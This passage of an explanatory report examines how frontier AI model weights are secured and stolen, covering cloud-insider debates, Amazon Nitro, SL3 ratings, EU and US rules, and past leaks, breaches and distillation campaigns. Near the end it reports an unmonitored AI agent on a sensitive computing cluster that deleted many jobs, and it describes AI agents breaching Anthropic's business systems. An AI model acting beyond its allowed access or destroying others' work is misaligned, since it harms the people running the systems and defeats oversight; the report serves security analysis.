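For the fourth step he pointed to the design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Data centres would need most of the measures it describes to withstand physical attack, and he took the paper as a sign that they didn't yet have them.

Habryka thought a theft of this kind was unlikely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He mostly wanted Anthropic's promises to mean what they appeared to mean.

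Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, thought even this was far too high. He argued that the theft would be a serious crime, that executives could go to prison, and that being caught would permanently damage Microsoft. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over emissions tests when they had much less to gain.

Two Anthropic employees answered Habryka. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protection in every cloud and had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky argued that the policy didn't cover the scenario, because since May 2025 it had excluded sophisticated insiders, a term that could include people at partner companies.

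Habryka considered this a strange reading. Most people he had asked took "insider" to mean someone who worked for Anthropic. He estimated that the exemption would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100 if it included everyone at a cloud provider with access to the machines. Another participant pointed out that a large exemption also weakens the promise to stop criminals, because hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account.

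Karnofsky then said he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights, and he doubted that partners had thousands of them. In his reading, staff who could reach the machines without that authorisation still counted as attackers Anthropic had promised to resist. He had the impression that it did resist them, but added that the decision wasn't his and that he didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners.

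If Karnofsky is right about the policy, Anthropic is keeping its promise only if a provider's staff can't get the weights by physical means, which is a question of fact rather than wording.

### Amazon's Nitro system

Another participant in the debate argued that they can't, citing Amazon's Nitro system. Nitro is the custom hardware and software underneath Amazon's rented servers. It moves jobs such as networking and storage onto separate cards and leaves only a small hypervisor on the main processor. Amazon says it built Nitro so that no employee, whatever their rank, can log in to the underlying machine or read a customer's memory. Administrators in ordinary data centres can usually override the rules, but Nitro has no account with that power.

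The security company NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design for Amazon in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine these claims. The participant concluded that physical access to a server doesn't by itself give access to its data, and that any competent cloud provider has comparable protections.

Habryka answered that researchers have a long history of breaking into systems when they have unlimited access to the hardware. He believed that a moderately skilled team could read the weights from a typical server while it was running Claude.

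Both arguments are partly right because they concern different attackers. Nitro protects well against a lone administrator who misuses an account. It also protects drives well, since servers with built-in solid-state drives encrypt them with AES-XTS, the mode that LUKS uses, and destroy the keys when the customer stops the machine. But NCC Group reviewed the design and Amazon's claims about its administrative interfaces, and did not test whether a server withstands someone attaching equipment to its motherboard. Interposer attacks in 2025 showed that even processors with encrypted memory can be vulnerable to this.

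Habryka's scenario also treats the provider itself as the attacker. Amazon designs Nitro and writes its software, so a group with enough backing inside the company could in principle change it. This would be much harder than sending one technician into a server room, because it would need the cooperation of more people, who might refuse or talk. The review doesn't cover this kind of attack, so outsiders can't tell how hard it would be.

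There is even less evidence about Google and Microsoft. Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than the other two companies', but offered no tests to support this.

Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that third parties hosting its models must have equivalent security controls, including approval before anyone gets access, separation from other customers, audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders. It didn't name encryption among these requirements.

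Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still named corporate spies among the attackers the company defends against, and still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights. It still didn't say whether a cloud provider's employees count as insiders. Anthropic had also dropped the fixed lists of required controls that earlier versions of its policy contained, because it found them too rigid, so outsiders now have fewer specific promises to check.

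### The ratings reported in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. SL3 should stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not a capable state.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has closely studied the two companies' security, agreed on the record. She told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that AI companies could do much more and should be required to.

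Anthropic objected to how the newspaper described the assessments. According to Faisal, Anthropic said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, because an outside assessor can miss controls that a company keeps private, such as those behind the redactions in Anthropic's reports. But it can also miss weaknesses, so the lack of access doesn't show that the true level is higher.

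Other evidence also suggests a rating of about SL3. In February and August, Anthropic described security that aims to stop most non-state attackers but doesn't yet stop leading states, which is roughly SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of companies' internal models, also describes frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. These sources aren't fully independent, because commentators and assessors draw on what companies publish. Reuters couldn't verify the Financial Times report. OpenAI has published less than Anthropic, so its rating depends mostly on the two unnamed sources and Rosen.

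A rating just below SL3 is weak evidence of whether a company encrypts its disks. RAND's requirements for encrypted storage belong to the two lowest levels, so a company could have encrypted every drive and still miss SL3 because too many employees can read the weights. Rosen's recommendations likewise focus on other measures. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that she wants companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. All three could slow down the development of new models, whereas encrypting a drive is almost no burden to a developer.

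Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and its security expertise with the companies. That could help with the attackers that Anthropic leaves out of scope, since states' methods are the hardest for a private company to learn about.

### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union has the most specific rules on encryption. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

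Under the Code, companies should encrypt unreleased weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys in a Trusted Platform Module or something comparable. They should decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into non-persistent memory. While the weights are in use, companies should protect them with confidential computing and attestation, as appropriate. A company can choose other measures if they achieve the same aim.

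A LUKS volume with a 256-bit cipher and a key sealed in the server's TPM would meet most of the storage requirement, but it would not help meet the requirement on weights in use. The Code is therefore closer to RAND's higher levels than an ordinary promise of encryption at rest is, although companies could decide under the words "as appropriate" that confidential computing isn't practical yet.

The Code also requires each company to set a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop. The goal has to cover insiders and outside attackers who aren't states. This could make it harder for a company to leave every employee with access to the weights out of its goal, depending on how strictly the EU's AI Office reads the requirement.

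California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law leaves the choice of measures to the developer and doesn't require encryption in storage or in use. A developer could comply by describing controls like Anthropic's ten, and the state could then hold it to that description. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks and doesn't specify which encryption developers must use.

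US agencies have gone further in voluntary guidance. In April 2024 the NSA and its partners, including agencies from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, advised organisations that deploy AI to isolate stored weights aggressively. They suggested a protected vault, a tightly restricted, separate part of the network, or a hardware security module. They also recommended hardware protections for the storage where feasible. A 2025 guide by several of the same agencies on data used in AI systems recommends encrypting data at rest, in transit and during processing, and names AES-256 as the usual standard. The guide mainly covers training and operating data, but the same methods work for weight files.

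The rules also differ on which thefts a company has to report and how soon. Under the EU Code, a company that discovers a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, should tell the AI Office within five days. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. But California's definition covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so that part of the law wouldn't require a developer to report other thefts of weights.

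## Leaks and thefts on record

Few laws require AI companies to report stolen weights, so most public cases are either leaks that nobody could hide or incidents that a company chose to disclose. None is a confirmed theft of weights from a frontier developer's own systems.

### Weights that got out

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four models, about 235 GB at two bytes per weight. The files almost certainly came from a copy Meta had sent to an approved applicant. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but this did little good because so many people already had their own. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops.

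Encrypted drives at Meta or at the recipients' universities couldn't have prevented this leak. Meta deliberately gave researchers readable files, and the researchers had to unlock their drives to use the model. Meta would have needed a way to let them run the model without a readable copy, and GPUs with confidential computing were not yet in general use.

A similar leak happened to Mistral in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's closed models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that the source was "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He described Miqu as an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working with customers quickly.

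The leaked Mistral model was quantised, meaning that each weight was stored with fewer bits. The largest file was under 50 GB, compared with 140 GB at two bytes per weight, and the model still worked well enough for people to recognise it. That supports RAND's advice to assume a thief will settle for a much smaller copy. Mistral had also watermarked the model, which can help an owner trace a leak but can't stop one. Disk encryption could not stop an employee who was allowed to use the files.

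In October 2022 Anlatan, a smaller company that runs the writing and image service NovelAI, announced that somebody had broken into its account on the code-hosting site GitHub and into other repositories. The stolen files that then circulated online included the weights of its image models. A repository service sends readable files to any account with permission, so encrypting the drives underneath would probably have made no difference.

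### Suspected thefts from frontier developers

As of December 5, 2026, no frontier developer or government has publicly confirmed that anyone stole weights from a frontier developer's own systems. Some outsiders assume it has happened in secret. In April 2026, after news that a group from an online forum had used Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview, a security commentator named Lindner told Fortune (2026) that China must already have breached it too. Lindner was guessing from how easily amateurs got in, and the claim concerns use of the model, which doesn't require a copy of the weights.

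The other known incidents at these companies exposed information about models rather than the models themselves. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. According to the newspaper, the hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Fortune first learned of Mythos because Anthropic had left details of it in a database that anyone could open.

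Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, mentions the October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national accused of bugging an executive conference room at the company. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights. Disk encryption wouldn't have stopped any of these incidents, because a messaging system shows readable text to whoever is logged in, a public database shows it to everyone, and a hidden microphone records people talking.

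### The contractors with a key to Claude

Anthropic pays outside companies whose workers write and rate conversations with its models. In April 2026 it received an outside tip and confirmed that a few of these contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program send prompts to a model and receive answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the incident based on Anthropic's August risk report.

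The contractors used the key on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Their access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Anthropic says that nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) and Fortune reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, probably in the same incident.

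Anthropic's statement about the weights is plausible because an API key lets its holder get answers from a model, while the weights stay on the servers that run it. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, the access also ran through the vendors' environment rather than Anthropic's main API. To take the weights, the contractors would have needed another flaw that led from that environment to the servers or the storage.

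Outsiders can't check whether a theft was found, because they don't have the logs and the public version of the August report leaves out caveats on six of the ten controls that protect the weights, without identifying which six. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The Trust had not asked for one when The Next Web's article appeared in August.

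The contractors could use a frontier model for two weeks without having its weights. That access may be as useful as stealing the weights to someone who wants answers to a few dangerous questions, but anyone who wants to use the model permanently or change it still needs the weights.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic runs a programme that invites outside researchers to look for such flaws. The agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales and personnel (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages in which employees discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

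Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its systems, which held business contacts and basic account records. It says Cathedral's researchers didn't reach customers' conversations, source code or weights. According to the company, they had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it kept data access to a minimum. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, to review the draft. He found that the researchers had uncovered a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*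 (2026).

Anthropic's statement about weights has better support here than in the contractors' case, because the intruder has also given an account. Cathedral wanted to show how vulnerable a leading AI company is, and reaching the weights would have been by far its most impressive finding, but press accounts of its draft don't mention this. However, if Cathedral did leave out some of its activity, Anthropic must be relying on its own logs for the rest. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which suggests that it missed some.

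Cathedral went no further than salaries and messages, but a hostile intruder might have. Internal messages can reveal who has access to the weights and what those people are working on, which would help someone impersonate a colleague. Disk encryption wouldn't keep those messages from an intruder, because business software decrypts its records for anyone it accepts as a user.

### Copying a model through its answers

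Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of a more capable one, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A competitor can also do it without permission, by sending another company's model a huge number of prompts and training its own model on the answers until it responds similarly. This doesn't require access to the teacher's weights.

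In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based companies had carried out industrial-scale distillation attacks on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). OffSeq's *US says Chinese firms extracted billions of tokens from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the agencies dated the campaigns back to at least late 2024 and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens. Just Security notes that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

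Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company has disrupted campaigns by seven labs based in China since February. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot AI. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account, which could pass for a busy software company's usage.

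The labs especially wanted Claude's reasoning, the working notes it writes before it answers, because a model trained on the steps learns more than one trained on the answers alone. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of these notes, but some labs found ways to get the originals. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training.

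Anthropic attributes these campaigns with high confidence, but its evidence is in its own account records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' warning supports the general picture but may not be fully independent, since the agencies probably relied in part on what US developers told them.

Encrypting the disk, the memory or the connection to the user can't prevent distillation, because distillation uses the model's outputs, which customers have to be able to read. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens of output, the whole campaign came to about 600 GB of text over three months, or roughly 0.6 megabits per second, which is very little extra traffic for a popular service.

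Developers therefore try to detect fraudulent accounts and to make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk skills. Alibaba's alleged total is about 15,000 times that number. Anthropic's defences replace some of Claude's visible reasoning with paraphrases. When Anthropic tested them by training models on protected transcripts, the gains fell clearly in coding and hacking but not consistently in biology, according to rud.is. In August the newest of these defences covered only Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust".

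A distilled model learns only from the original's answers to the competitor's questions. It is not a copy, and it usually remains weaker than the original. Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive as developers make distillation harder and check customers more strictly.

### The cases compared

| Case | Route | State of the data when taken | Effect of disk encryption |
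|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | An intruder in code repositories | Readable files, including weights | Probably none |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Someone passed on a copy meant for approved researchers | Readable weights | None, because Meta sent them out readable |
| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | A hacker in the messaging system | Readable text, no weights | None |
| Miqu, 2024 | A customer's employee uploaded a copy | Readable weights in compressed form | None, because the employee was allowed to use them |
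| Anthropic's contractors, 2026 | An API key obtained through a flaw | Answers from the models; no weights, according to Anthropic | None |
| Cathedral, 2026 | Flaws in other companies' business software | Readable records and messages; no weights, according to Anthropic | None |
| Distillation, since at least late 2024 | Fraudulent accounts | Answers from the models | None |

### What the record leaves out

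The last column may understate how useful disk encryption is, because when a thief steals a locked drive and can't read it, there is no leak to report. The company may record the theft as a lost drive, and the thief has no reason to mention it. Most US state laws on personal data don't require a company to tell the people affected when a lost device was properly encrypted. If thieves took ten locked drives and also hacked one running server, the public might hear only about the hack, the one case out of eleven in which encryption failed.

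The record also leaves out thefts that nobody noticed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a careful thief causes no visible damage. Anthropic found out about the contractors only through an outsider's tip, and it discovered an unmonitored AI agent on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources only because the agent had deleted a large number of jobs. For eleven months, one setting disabled the filters against biological weapons for vendors' workers and also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

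None of these three problems was a theft of weights, but they show how long a fault can last even at a company that looks for faults and publishes them. A spy who secretly copied weights would be harder to find than an agent that deletes other people's work.

Companies can also notice an intrusion and keep it to themselves. OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 hack within months, but the public learned of it only from a newspaper more than a year later. The cases that become public quickly tend to involve people who want attention, such as the anonymous uploaders of LLaMA and Miqu or a start-up that sells security. A government that stole a model would gain most by using it in secret, so the public cases are weak evidence of how often governments steal models.
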